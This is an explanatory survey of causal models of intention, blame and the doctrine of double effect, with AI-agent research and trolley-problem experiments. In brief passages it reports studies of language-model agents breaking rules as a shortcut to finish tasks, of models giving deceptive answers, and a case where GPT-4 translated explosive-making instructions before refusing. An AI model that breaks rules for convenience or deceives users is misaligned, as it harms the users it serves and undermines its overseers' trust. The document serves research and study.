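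An agent is less blameworthy when the alternative had a high cost. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob acted, so δ = 1, but if dying has a cost of 90 and N is 100, Bob's blameworthiness is only 0.1. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. For a doctor who prescribed a dangerous drug without reading the warnings, we can use the probabilities he would have had if he had read them.

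A case by Harry Frankfurt shows that an agent can also intend a death without being blameworthy for it in this sense. Jones poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was watching and would otherwise have persuaded him to shoot Smith. Jones intended the death, and the poisoning caused it by the Halpern-Pearl test. But if we assume Black was certain to succeed, Smith would have died whatever Jones did, so δ = 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could really be certain of Black's success. The poisoning can be a cause even when δ is zero because the causation test can hold Black's inaction fixed, while δ compares whole courses of events.

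Praise works differently. An agent gets no praise for a good result he did not intend, and the formula usually compares his act only with the default. If it also considered other alternatives, Bob would deserve praise for Tom's survival every time he didn't shoot him.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as the three components of moral responsibility. They do not combine the three, because it is unclear how people do so, and therefore offer no rule for deciding whether an act is permissible.

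A program can compute blameworthiness in time that grows polynomially with the number of settings and actions. Computing intentions is probably much harder, because the program has to find a set of outcomes that works and then check that no smaller subset does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, like deciding whether an event is part of an actual cause. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems are harder than checking a plan for double effect, which is co-NP-complete. But people rarely act for more than a few reasons, so in practice a program may only need to check small sets. With 20 outcome variables, there are over a million possible sets, but only 1,350 have one to three variables.

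### Ward and colleagues' definition for AI agents

Researchers often avoid saying that an AI system intends anything, because the word has no agreed meaning for machines. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, building on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. They used structural causal influence models, which add decisions and utilities to a structural causal model. In these models, the agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation it observes.

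Their main change is to separate cases where an agent intends an outcome from cases where it gets lucky. In one example, a spy sends false signals to lure enemy submarines into minefields. He intentionally causes the submarines to go east if the mines are there and his signal arrives, but not if the signal is lost and they wander into the minefield by chance, even though he wanted that result.

To capture this, Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome only in some settings of the exogenous variables. An agent following policy π intentionally causes an outcome in a given setting if:

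1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, each paired with a set of settings, and the settings paired with this outcome include the given one.
2. Guaranteeing those outcomes in those settings would make some alternative policy at least as good as π.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough.

Ward and colleagues raise two objections to the earlier definition, both about the step from affecting a variable to intending a particular value. They imagine a recommender system that earns utility when a user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the system the most utility. Because the earlier definition selects the best value that might occur, it implies that the system intends the user to fall asleep, which it cannot influence, and does not intend the user to watch while awake, which was its reason for choosing the content. The new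 definition reverses both conclusions, because guaranteeing that the user falls asleep would give the system no reason to change its policy.

It also handles large reference sets better, because it compares the chosen policy with one alternative at a time. One suitable comparison is enough to establish an intention, so adding alternatives can create intentions but never remove them. Daniel intends to support clinics even when programme 2 is in the set, and Louis intends to kill even when he has poison. However, this makes some intentions too easy to establish. If the set includes stepping in front of a bus, someone reading at home counts as intending to stay alive by reading.

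### Intention and actual causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Suppose the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome in a setting where the agent intends it. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would then change nothing, so we could drop the setting, which contradicts condition 3. The alternative must therefore lead to a different outcome, so the outcome depends on the agent's decision.

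This argument establishes more than the theorem requires. Because it never holds a backup cause fixed, it shows that the decision must be a but-for cause, which brings back the problem of Suzy and Billy. If Suzy knows that Billy will throw his rock whenever she does not throw hers, she believes the bottle will shatter either way, so by this definition she does not intentionally shatter it. One defence of this result is that the shattering gave her no reason to throw, so she must have wanted something else, perhaps to be the one who broke it. The defence is less convincing for a hired killer who knows that a second killer is waiting. Under the definition, he does not intend the victim's death unless the model has a separate variable for the victim dying by his hand.

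Another of their theorems gives a quick check that uses only the graph. An agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. When Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well, no arrow runs from the car to his utility, so he cannot have intended to destroy it. The check rules out intent for people who do not care about the harm. A decent bystander in the switch case cares about the one person's death, so an arrow runs from that death to his utility, and showing that he did not intend it requires the model's numbers.

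Like the earlier definitions, this one leaves out oblique intent, so Ashton's bomber still does not intend the passengers' deaths.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

We cannot simply read an AI system's beliefs and utilities from its code, so Ward and colleagues also define intention behaviourally. An observer guarantees an outcome in the environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had this effect, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. They prove that this definition matches the original one when the agent chooses the best policy under every possible intervention and departs from an alternative only when doing so gives strictly higher utility.

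They illustrated the test on systems that are now several generations old. One was an agent that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. In its training levels, the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, so it had intended to get the coin.

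The language-model examples used OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help. In another example, they instructed it to make a user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards "monkey", so it intended the means as well as the end. These were single demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether a reply had changed in meaning.

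In one example, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but Ward and colleagues suggest two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Under either explanation, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome.

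That difficulty is general. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's beliefs change easily with its context, and that models readily role-play when given a description of a situation. If an experimenter writes "the outcome will happen anyway", the model may believe it or may only play along, and it is hard to tell which. Sensitivity to wording is a bigger obstacle for this test than a lack of capability, because the test depends on changing one fact and nothing else.

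### Later work on AI agents

Some of the work since 2025 replaces the yes-or-no definition with a measurement. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis, calculates how likely an agent's policy is to reach some state of the world, such as a collision. He compares this probability, P, with the highest and lowest that any permitted policy could achieve:

intention quotient = (P − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

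The difference between the highest and the lowest is the agent's *agency*, the extent to which its choices matter. If agency is low, a high quotient is weak evidence.

Cano Córdoba tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. In the original sequence of events, the quotient was 0.73, but agency was only 0.18, too low for a conclusion. He then varied the conditions, for example by removing the truck or drying the road, and averaged the results. A driver programmed to hit the pedestrian when it got the chance scored 0.86, one that ignored the pedestrian scored 0.53, and a cautious one scored 0.14. Values above 0.75 counted as evidence of intention and values below 0.25 as evidence against it, so the result for the driver that ignored the pedestrian was inconclusive. The scores match how he designed the drivers, but he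 did not check them against people's judgments.

The quotient does not distinguish an aim from a foreseen side effect, which is a serious drawback for modelling double effect. In the switch case, the one person is certain to die if the bystander pulls the lever and certain to survive otherwise, so a bystander who pulls it has an intention quotient of 1 for the death, with full agency. If we permit only policies that save the five, every remaining policy kills the one, so agency falls to 0 and the evidence of intention disappears. As with the reference set, the result depends on which alternatives the modeller allows.

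Other researchers question how much of a mind an agent needs to have intentions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers reinforcement-learning agents that learn from reward without building a model of the world. It applies a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff, on which someone intends a result if they want it, believe their act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This definition does not require planning, so such an agent might qualify, though the paper admits it may be stretching the word "belief". Ward and colleagues' subjective definition could not apply directly to such an agent, because that definition requires the agent's causal model. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) are more sceptical. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that even with a formal causal model of the agent, what it means for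 the agent to have an intention remains "up for negotiation".

Experimenters have begun to test whether models misbehave because the misbehaviour is useful. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) put language-model agents in realistic tasks where breaking a rule offered a shortcut. Violations were rare overall, but making the shortcut more useful or necessary increased them more than raising the stakes did. This is consistent with the agents sometimes breaking rules as a means to finishing the task, but the study found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users and made no claims about hidden intent.

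*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) comes closer to the distinction between means and side effects. Its experiments on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, measure which answer a model prefers before it generates text. One set of interventions tests whether misleading the recipient contributed to that preference. A model can give a misleading answer without the misleading effect having influenced its choice, just as a bystander can kill someone without the death having influenced his.

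These definitions largely leave out groups of agents. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) note that the research they cite on causal definitions of intention, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and by Ward and colleagues, does not consider collective agents. Their framework identifies when one can treat several agents as a single agent, but does not define what that agent intends. The gap also matters for blame, because if each of many fishermen rightly expects the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness for the collapse of the fish stock, although together they could have prevented it.

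None of this work determines whether an act is permissible. Cano Córdoba's method produces evidence for an inquiry after an accident. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) sort research on deceptive systems into four risk levels, each with its own safeguards, based on the harm the research could do rather than what the researchers intend. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm an agent expects from a decision relative to a baseline decision that would have caused no harm. This definition would supply another ingredient of double effect, but not a rule for combining expected harm with intention. To judge permissibility, a modeller would have to pass the computed intentions to a separate rule, for instance by entering them in HERA in place of the hand-written intention set.

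## How the models weigh a harmful means against lives saved

A model that identifies what an agent intended, or which harms serve as means, still needs a rule for deciding whether the act is permissible. The proposed rules differ most when a harmful means would save many people. We can compare them in a version of the loop case where the bystander means well, the trolley's collision with the man counts as the harm, and the number of people on the main track grows from five to a million.

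### The veto in HERA

HERA forbids turning the trolley no matter how many people that would save, because its ban on bad consequences that cause good ones depends only on whether the utilities are positive or negative, not on their size.

Lindner and colleagues define a graded number, "belief in permissibility", but it measures the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is unsure what people value can hold several causal agency models at once, each with a probability. Its belief in permissibility is the total probability of the models in which the action is permissible.

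In Lindner and colleagues' example, a robot doesn't know whether it would be right to kill three people or to bake them a cake. The robot starts with four equally likely models, in which deaths and cakes are each either good or bad. Double effect permits the killing in the two models where deaths are good, so the robot gives a probability of 0.5 that the killing is permissible. Lindner and colleagues assume people are four times as likely to condemn a death if deaths are bad as if they are good. After the robot sees one person condemn a death, the probability falls to 0.2.

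The same method applies to the robot that lies to Mr. Smith about the junkyard. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to false beliefs being bad and 0.1 to their being neutral. The probability it assigns to the lie being permissible is then 0.1, whether his health is worth 5 or 5 million, and can rise only if the robot assigns a lower probability to the means being bad.

### The cap in the 2015 weighted sum

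The formula that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published in 2015 has no veto. It gives a weight of 0.8 to the agent's inferred intention and 0.2 to the net number of lives saved, so an intention to harm lowers the prediction without ruling the act out. In the loop case, the bystander certainly intends the collision, which makes the probability of intended harm 1. With five people saved and one killed, the calculation is:

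- The intention term is S(0) = 1 / (1 + exp(4.9)), or about 0.007.
- The lives term is S(4), or about 0.77.
- The prediction is 0.8 × 0.007 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.16.

Almost all of the 0.16 comes from the lives term. The intention term alone predicts that fewer than 1% of people would call the act permissible.

Saving more people raises the prediction only a little. For x net lives, the lives term is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3x)), which approaches 1 as x grows but never exceeds it. The formula therefore gives at most 0.8 × 0.007 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.21. The prediction is already 0.20 at ten net lives, and increasing that to a million adds about one percentage point.

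This cap is an extrapolation, because in the experiment the net number of lives saved ranged only from −4 to 4 and the harm was never a means.

The formula also has a floor when an observer is certain that the agent meant no harm. The intention term is then 0.89 and contributes 0.71 to the prediction, however many people die as a side effect. The formula therefore predicts that about 71% of people would call it permissible to divert a trolley onto a thousand people to save one, if the agent's good intentions were beyond doubt, compared with at most 21% for using one man to save a million. Normally, an observer would suspect the intentions of someone who diverted the trolley, and this would lower the score.

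### The noisy-or model

In his 2018 thesis, Kleiman-Weiner replaced the weighted sum with a formula built from "noisy-or" components. A noisy-or is a probabilistic version of "or", in which each of several causes has some probability of bringing about the result, and the result fails to occur only if every cause fails to produce it. Here the result is that the act is impermissible, and the three possible causes are that the agent intended harm, that he did not intend to help, and that he did not minimise the harm he caused.

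Let h be the probability that he intended harm and p the probability that he intended to help. Let G be the utility gap, which is how much better the expected outcome would have been under the best available action. The formula has three steps:

- intention part = h + (1 − p) × (1 − h)
- harm part = 1 − 1 / (1 + G)
- impermissibility = intention part + harm part × (1 − intention part)

The harm part applies only to actions that cause harm, so the formula judges omissions by their intentions alone. Subtracting impermissibility from 1 and simplifying gives

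permissibility = (1 − h) × p / (1 + G)

In the loop case, h is 1, so the first factor is 0, which makes the result 0 whether the bystander saves five people or a million. If an observer were only 90% sure that he intended harm, the result could be at most 0.1. Saving more people cannot raise this limit, because the number saved enters the formula directly only through G. G is already 0, since turning the trolley is the best action available.

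Kleiman-Weiner calls double effect a "boundary case" of his more general theory, because the doctrine relates intention to permissibility without degrees. The formula fits this description when the observer is certain of the agent's intentions and the agent has chosen the best action, because h and p are then each 0 or 1 and the answer is yes or no. With G at 0, intermediate scores come only from uncertainty about intentions, much as HERA's belief in permissibility comes from uncertainty about values.

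The table compares the three rules for an agent known to mean well. It counts each life as 1 and ignores the small penalty for throwing a switch.

| Act | HERA | 2015 weighted sum | 2018 noisy-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one as a means, save five | Forbidden | 0.16 | 0 |
| Kill one as a means, save a million | Forbidden | 0.21 | 0 |
| Kill one as a side effect, save five | Permitted | 0.87 | 1 |
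| Kill one as a side effect, save five, when a brake would have saved all six | Permitted | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Kill five as a side effect, save one | Forbidden | 0.76 | 0.20 |

Only the noisy-or formula accounts for the unused brake. The best action would have saved one more person, so G is 1, which halves permissibility. This partly captures the doctrine's requirement to look for a less harmful way of reaching the same end. But G is an absolute number of lives, so one avoidable death also halves the score of someone who saves a million people.

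The last row matters because the weighted sum did badly on a similar case. It predicted 73% approval for Levine and colleagues' reversed switch case, but the actual figure was 29.8%. Since 94.7% of participants thought the agent acted to save the one person, the noisy-or formula gives 0.947 × 0.947 / 5, or about 18%, which is too low but much closer.

The noisy-or formula does worse when the intention to harm is explicit. About half of Levine and colleagues' participants still approved when told that the agent wanted the victim dead. If they believed what they read, h is 1 and the formula predicts that none of them would approve. The weighted sum predicts 16%, which is also far too low.

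Requiring an intention to help causes a further problem. Suppose the owner of a train company diverts a trolley only to protect his equipment, saving five people but killing one. He does not intend the death, and diverting the trolley is the best action available, but p is 0, so the formula gives his act the same score as a murder. This contradicts Scanlon's view that bad reasons need not make an act impermissible.

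### Rothfus's shared decision rule

HERA treats utilitarianism and double effect as separate formulas, and the user chooses between them. In *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning*, Rothfus (2024) instead proposes a framework in which various consequentialist theories and theories inspired by double effect can be seen as using the same decision rule with different inputs. Many philosophers take trolley problems to show that consequentialists, who judge actions only by their consequences, neglect the moral significance of a decision's causal structure. To make this criticism precise, Rothfus represents trolley problems as structural causal models with suitable additions.

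A simple calculation, separate from Rothfus's framework, illustrates how people can share a rule and disagree about an input. Suppose everyone agrees that an act is permissible if the number of people it saves is greater than the harm it does, but each death that serves as a means counts m times. Killing k people as a means to saving n is then permissible when

n > m × k

Suppose each death used as a means is multiplied by m. A consequentialist sets m at 1 and turns the trolley in the loop case to save five. Someone who sets m at 100 refuses to kill one person to save 100 but agrees to do it to save 101. An infinite m reproduces HERA's veto. The causal graph shows which deaths to multiply, but the value of m has to come from a moral judgment.

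A finite m would also have helped the smart home in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that would not evacuate people during a fire. If m were 5, the value of safety minus the weighted harm of the lights would be 10 − 5 = 5. The home could then switch on the lights, provided its designers also stopped listing them as an intended harm. Killing one person as a means to saving five would still be forbidden, because the five lives saved would not outweigh one death multiplied by 5.

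If m is infinite and the agent multiplies each harm by its probability, even a 1% chance that someone will die as a means outweighs any number of lives saved. An absolutist therefore needs another way to handle risk, such as a probability below which the ban does not apply.

### What people judge and what is right

A score of 0.16 predicts that 16% of people will call turning the trolley permissible, not that the act is 16% permissible. Participants in the 2015 experiment answered yes or no, so the share who said yes could fall between 0 and 1 even if each of them applied an absolute rule. A graded score therefore suits a model of what people judge. The score is capped at 0.21, so the formula predicts that about four people in five would reject a harmful means even if it saved a million lives. A survey could test that prediction.

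However, yes-or-no questions can't show whether people would compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, used a dilemma that allows compromise. A country is certain to win a war, but 6 million conscripted soldiers will die if it uses only conventional weapons. It can also bomb civilians to demoralise the enemy, and every four civilians it kills will save about six soldiers. If it kills 4 million civilians, the enemy will surrender immediately and almost no soldiers will die. The civilian deaths are a means, as in the textbook case of the second bomber pilot, but participants could choose how many to accept.

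Guzmán and colleagues tested a suggestion by the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene that people experience the prohibition on inflicting harm as a non-negotiable demand. If so, people would choose to kill either no civilians or as many as it takes to save all the soldiers. But many chose a number in between. Their choices also passed a strict test of consistency, meaning roughly that each person's answers to 21 versions of the dilemma fitted a single ranking of the possible outcomes.

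These compromises also suggest that a constant m does not describe how people judge. Each civilian death saves 1.5 soldiers, so its net value is 1.5 − m. Under the rule, killing all 4 million is best if m is below 1.5, and killing none is best if m is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, every number is equally good, so an intermediate number is never better than both extremes. Someone who prefers to kill 2 million must therefore weigh the first deaths differently from the last. Engelmann and Waldmann's finding that people are sensitive to ratios may not carry over to harmful means, because the harm in their experiments was a side effect.

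No survey can determine whether the bystander *may* turn the trolley. The traditional Catholic version of the doctrine forbids killing an innocent person as a means, whatever the benefit. According to McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, other deontologists also believe that morality sometimes forbids producing the best outcome, but they allow exceptions, especially when nothing else would avoid a catastrophe. Rawling, in *Deontology*, calls a ban that applies only up to a certain point a "threshold constraint". HERA's veto represents the absolute ban, a finite m is one way to represent a threshold constraint, and the 2015 formula represents neither.

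A threshold can be a fixed number of lives or a ratio of lives saved to lives taken. Suppose the ban on harmful means lapses once 1,000 lives are at stake, and only the numbers matter from then on. An agent could then kill 900 people as a means to saving 1,001, but could not kill even one to save 999. With a ratio of m = 1,000 instead, the agent could kill only one person to save 1,001 and would need more than 900,000 lives at stake to justify killing 900.

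A machine that used the 2015 score to make decisions would need a cutoff, and choosing one would mean taking a moral position. With a cutoff of 0.5, the machine would never use a harmful means, because the score for intended harm cannot exceed 0.21. With a cutoff of 0.15, it would refuse to use a harmful means for a net gain of three lives but would use one for a net gain of four. The experiment gives no reason to prefer either cutoff. With both, the machine would also permit killing a thousand people as a side effect of saving one, if it was certain that the agent meant no harm.

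## Experiments on causal structure and moral judgment

HERA, the weighted sum and the noisy-or formula each give very different verdicts on a harm depending on whether it is a means or a side effect. If people judged the same way, their approval would fall steeply whenever an experimenter turned a side effect into a means and changed nothing else. In experiments that come close to this, approval usually falls only a little, and sometimes not at all.

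### Four trolley cases and 5,000 people

*A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues, 2007) reports how about 5,000 visitors to a public website judged trolley stories between September 2003 and January 2004. Each visitor read several stories, but the analysis used only the first, so that earlier answers could not affect the results.

In the switch case, 89% of participants said that turning the train was permissible. In the footbridge case, 11% said the same of pushing the man. This gap is the best-known evidence that people follow something like double effect. But the two cases differ in more than causal structure. Pushing the man involves touching him, and it creates a new threat to him, while turning the train redirects an existing threat.

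Hauser and colleagues therefore compared the loop case with a nearly identical case called man-in-front. There, a heavy object sits on the loop just behind the man and would stop the train without him. The man still dies, but stopping the train no longer depends on hitting him. The table compares their results with the 2015 formula of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, assuming that being hit counts as harm.

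| Case | Role of the harm | People who called it permissible | 2015 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Side effect | 89% | 81% |
| Man-in-front | Side effect | 72% | 81% |
| Loop | Means | 56% | 16% |
| Footbridge | Means | 11% | 16% |

The formula fits three of the cases well but the loop case poorly. It predicts that approval will drop by 65 points from the man-in-front case to the loop case, but the actual drop was 16 points. Assuming that only about a quarter of people count the hit as an intended harm would fix this, but the formula would then no longer fit the footbridge case.

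HERA's veto has the same problem, because it forbids both the loop and the footbridge. The multiplier m from the previous section, which counts a death used as a means m times, has it too. Approving of the loop case requires an m below 5, while rejecting the push requires an m of 5 or more. More than half of the participants approved of the loop and only a ninth approved of the push, so a multiplier that depends on causal structure alone can't describe both groups.

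The drop in approval from the switch to the loop is also less informative than it looks. Approval fell by 33 points, but it was already 17 points lower in man-in-front than in the switch, even though the death in man-in-front is still a side effect. Perhaps people dislike complicated track layouts, or find it harder to believe that the plan will work.

Most participants could not give a reason that accounted for their pattern of answers. Hauser and colleagues took this to mean that people may apply the principle of double effect without knowing it. If they are right, asking people to explain their judgments is a poor way to test a causal model of those judgments, and researchers have to compare the judgments across cases instead.

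### The meta-analysis

Other studies have not always found even the 16-point gap. Mikhail's earlier figures were 62% for man-in-front and 48% for the loop. Zimmerman found 89% approval of both in a 2013 study, and Joshua May found 77% for both in an unpublished one.

Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 studies with 24,058 participants to test whether people judge harm caused as a means to be worse than harm caused as a side effect. They included unpublished experiments because journals are more likely to publish positive results. Some of the scenarios didn't involve trolleys. In one type, bleach is spreading towards five rare books, and someone can either divert it towards a sixth book or use the sixth book to divert it.

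The pooled effect was real, but its size depended heavily on whether the agent touched the victim:

| Type of study | With personal contact | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Different people rated each case | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| The same people rated both cases | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The numbers measure the gap between means and side effects in standard deviations (roughly the typical spread of people's ratings). The two rows use slightly different measures, so they are not directly comparable.

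When people answered yes-or-no questions about harms without contact, the odds of approving were 2.18 times as high for a side effect as for a means. At that ratio, if 72% of people approved of a harm as a side effect, about 54% would approve of the same harm as a means, which is close to what Hauser and colleagues found. The estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 69%.

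Fiery Cushman, who worked on several of these experiments, thinks the effect is real but very small. He estimates it at about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale of wrongness once the other differences between stories are removed. People rate the switch case near 4 and the footbridge case near 5 on such a scale, whereas the doctrine permits the first and forbids the second.

Feltz and May consider three readings of their result:

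- The means/side-effect distinction plays no real part in ordinary moral thinking, and what people mind is violence.
- People do care about the distinction, but contact helps them notice it, much as having your eyes open helps you see that something is red.
- People care mainly about the combination, harm that is both a means and up close.

They doubt the sceptical reading because a small effect remains when there is no contact, even in stories about property. They leave open which of the other two readings is correct.

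Their comparison cannot show whether contact changes how much the distinction between means and side effect matters, because in the studies they classed as involving contact, the agent touched someone in the means story but not in the side-effect story. Some of the larger gap may therefore come from contact alone, which would make the act seem worse in any story. An experimenter has to vary contact and the distinction separately. Joshua Greene and others did this in 2009 and found that harming someone as a means mattered more when the agent used personal force, meaning the force of his own muscles.

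### Replications in other countries

In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries on every inhabited continent. In every group of countries, participants judged an act to be worse when it involved personal force. In the Western group, force and intention also interacted as Greene had reported. In the Eastern and Southern groups, the evidence for this interaction was inconclusive and varied with which participants the researchers excluded.

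Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected the largest data set, reported in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, with 70,000 responses in ten languages to the switch, loop and footbridge cases. According to a 2025 study, *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, the three cases ranked in the same order in all 42 countries, though people in Eastern countries were generally less willing to accept a sacrifice. Awad and colleagues suggested that the shared order comes from basic cognitive processes and not from cultural norms, but according to the 2025 study they had no evidence for this.

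A shared order also supports double effect less strongly than it may seem, because the three cases did not include man-in-front. People in a country could rank the loop below the switch for the same unknown reason that made Hauser's participants less happy with man-in-front.

Approval rates vary considerably even for the standard stories. *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a 2021 study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, reports that about half of people usually approve of pushing the man, compared with 11% on Hauser's website. The Nicaraguan participants themselves were very willing to sacrifice one person for five. A model fitted to the percentages in one sample may therefore fail in the next, so it is safer to use the model to predict how the cases rank by approval.

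### Whether intention explains the difference

Kleiman-Weiner's models penalise a harmful means only indirectly, by predicting that people will infer a worse intention from it and disapprove for that reason. Cushman and Young (2011) tested this link with stories that had no moral content.

The experiments started from a pair of rescue stories. A boat pilot can save five drowning swimmers only by accelerating so hard that his passenger falls off and drowns. In the side-effect version, the fall is only a result of the acceleration. In the means version, the passenger's weight is slowing the boat, so the pilot needs him to fall off. The pilot never touches the passenger in either version, which removes the usual confound of physical contact.

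In the harmless stories, playful seals that the pilot wants to photograph replace the swimmers, and some seaweed replaces the passenger. People were more inclined to say that the pilot intended to lose the seaweed when losing it was a means, but no more inclined to say that he caused the loss. Whether the pilot acted or failed to act mainly affected judgments of causation.

A further experiment used failed attempts and accidents. People still judged a harmful means more severely than a harmful side effect when an agent tried to bring about a harm and failed, but not when the harm came about by accident. Since nobody intends an accident, this is what one would expect if the distinction depends on intention.

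These results support the way Kleiman-Weiner's models derive permissibility from causal structure. They also suggest why the effect is small. Cushman argues that people who plan a harm usually also want it, and that others condemn them mostly for wanting it. When a story makes clear that the agent wishes nobody ill, harm used as a means may still remind people of ordinary intentional harm and make them judge slightly more harshly. On this account, the distinction between means and side effects influences moral judgment by accident, which would weaken arguments for double effect that rest on people's intuitions about cases.

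Mikhail disagrees. In *Universal moral grammar* (Mikhail, 2007), he proposes that people are intuitive lawyers with unspoken knowledge of two rules, double effect and a ban on intentional battery. Battery in law is roughly harmful contact that the victim has not agreed to. His proposal avoids the problem of closeness in the loop case, because a bystander who needs the trolley to hit the man intends a battery, which is already prohibited, even if he does not intend a death. But the push also uses battery as a means, so the two rules by themselves do not explain why 56% of people accept diverting the trolley in the loop case and 11% accept the push.

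### Longer causal chains

Moral judgments may also depend on how close an action is to a harm in the causal chain. Engelmann and Waldmann (2021) describe such a pattern in *A causal proximity effect in moral judgment*.

HERA cannot represent such an effect because it treats every link as certain and ignores the number of steps. Probabilistic models can represent it more easily. If each link works 80% of the time, a one-link chain leads to the harm with probability 0.8 and a three-link chain with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. An agent who knows this expects less harm from the longer chain, and an observer who uses Kleiman-Weiner's approach can take that into account.

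### Why the order of two dilemmas matters

People are less willing to approve of pulling the lever in the switch case if they have read the footbridge case first. Reading the switch case first barely changes their opinion of the push in the footbridge case. A simple wish to be consistent would not explain this difference, because it should shift both judgments.

Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain the asymmetry by the shapes of the two causal models. The switch case is a fork, so a reader can focus on either the path to the rescue or the path to the death and leave the other in the background. The footbridge case is a chain from the push to the death to the rescue, so a reader can think about the push and the death without considering the rescue, but cannot trace the path to the rescue without considering the death.

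They argue that people by default attend to the rescue in the switch case and to the killing in the footbridge case. Someone who has just read the footbridge case carries that focus over to the switch case, which has a matching path from action to death. Someone who has just read the switch case has been attending to a path from action to rescue that doesn't pass through a death. The footbridge case has no such path, so that focus doesn't carry over.

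In their first experiment, they recruited 197 people online and kept 172 after removing those who dropped out, rushed or failed a simple logic question. Each person read both cases, in one of two orders, with three lives at stake against one. After each story, participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (certainly not) to 6 (certainly).

| Case | Average rating when read first | Average rating when read second |
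|---|---|---|
| Switch | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Footbridge | 2.40 | 2.45 |

Reading about the push lowered the rating of the switch case by 0.89 points, while reading about the switch case changed the rating of the push by 0.05, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The push might simply arouse stronger emotions, which linger. To test this, Wiegmann and Waldmann devised a case in which the push is benevolent. Three people are standing on the track, and their bodies would stop the trolley before it reached a fourth person further along. A bystander can push the three to safety, but the trolley will then kill the fourth. This is also a chain, but with the rescue in the middle and the death at the end. People generally approved of the rescue. If bad feelings carried over, reading about the man on the bridge first should have lowered that approval. But the rating was no lower when people read the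 rescue second (4.34) than when they read it first (4.27).

Another objection is that people hold firmer views about the push than about the switch, so only their views about the switch change. Wiegmann and Waldmann therefore raised the number of lives at stake from three to 1,000. The push now scored 3.08, near the middle of the scale, and the switch scored 4.94, near the top. If firmness explained the effect, the switch should now have changed ratings of the push. Instead, the push still lowered the rating of the switch, to 3.66, and the rating of the push rose only to 3.37, which was not a significant change.

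They also asked people directly how they saw the action, on a scale from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). The switch case scored 3.95 when people read it first and 3.13 when they read it after the push case. This is the best evidence that reading the push case first changes what people attend to, not just how harshly they answer.

The theory predicts that reading another dilemma first should not affect approval of a harmful chain such as the push. In all four experiments that tested this order, average approval of the harmful chain was slightly higher when people read it second. None of the increases was significant, but a weak effect in that direction is hard to rule out.

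Contact is a problem here as well, because the agent attacks the victim directly in all the harmful chains. The experiments extended the result to stories about a fire, a shark and poisonous gas, but the harmful chains in them involve using an injured man as a battering ram, shooting someone off a pier and dragging a patient into a room full of gas. The loop case would be a better test, because it is a chain without an attack. If people judge by the shape of the causal model, reading the switch case first should not make them more willing to accept the loop. None of the six experiments tested this.

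Order effects also distort the measured gap between means and side effects. In the first experiment, the gap between the switch and the push is 2.00 points if we use only the story each person read first, but 1.53 if we average over both orders. Feltz and May averaged this way when a study showed both stories to the same people in different orders, so some of their estimates may be too low. Hauser and colleagues avoided the problem by using only first answers.

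### Which dilemmas feel difficult

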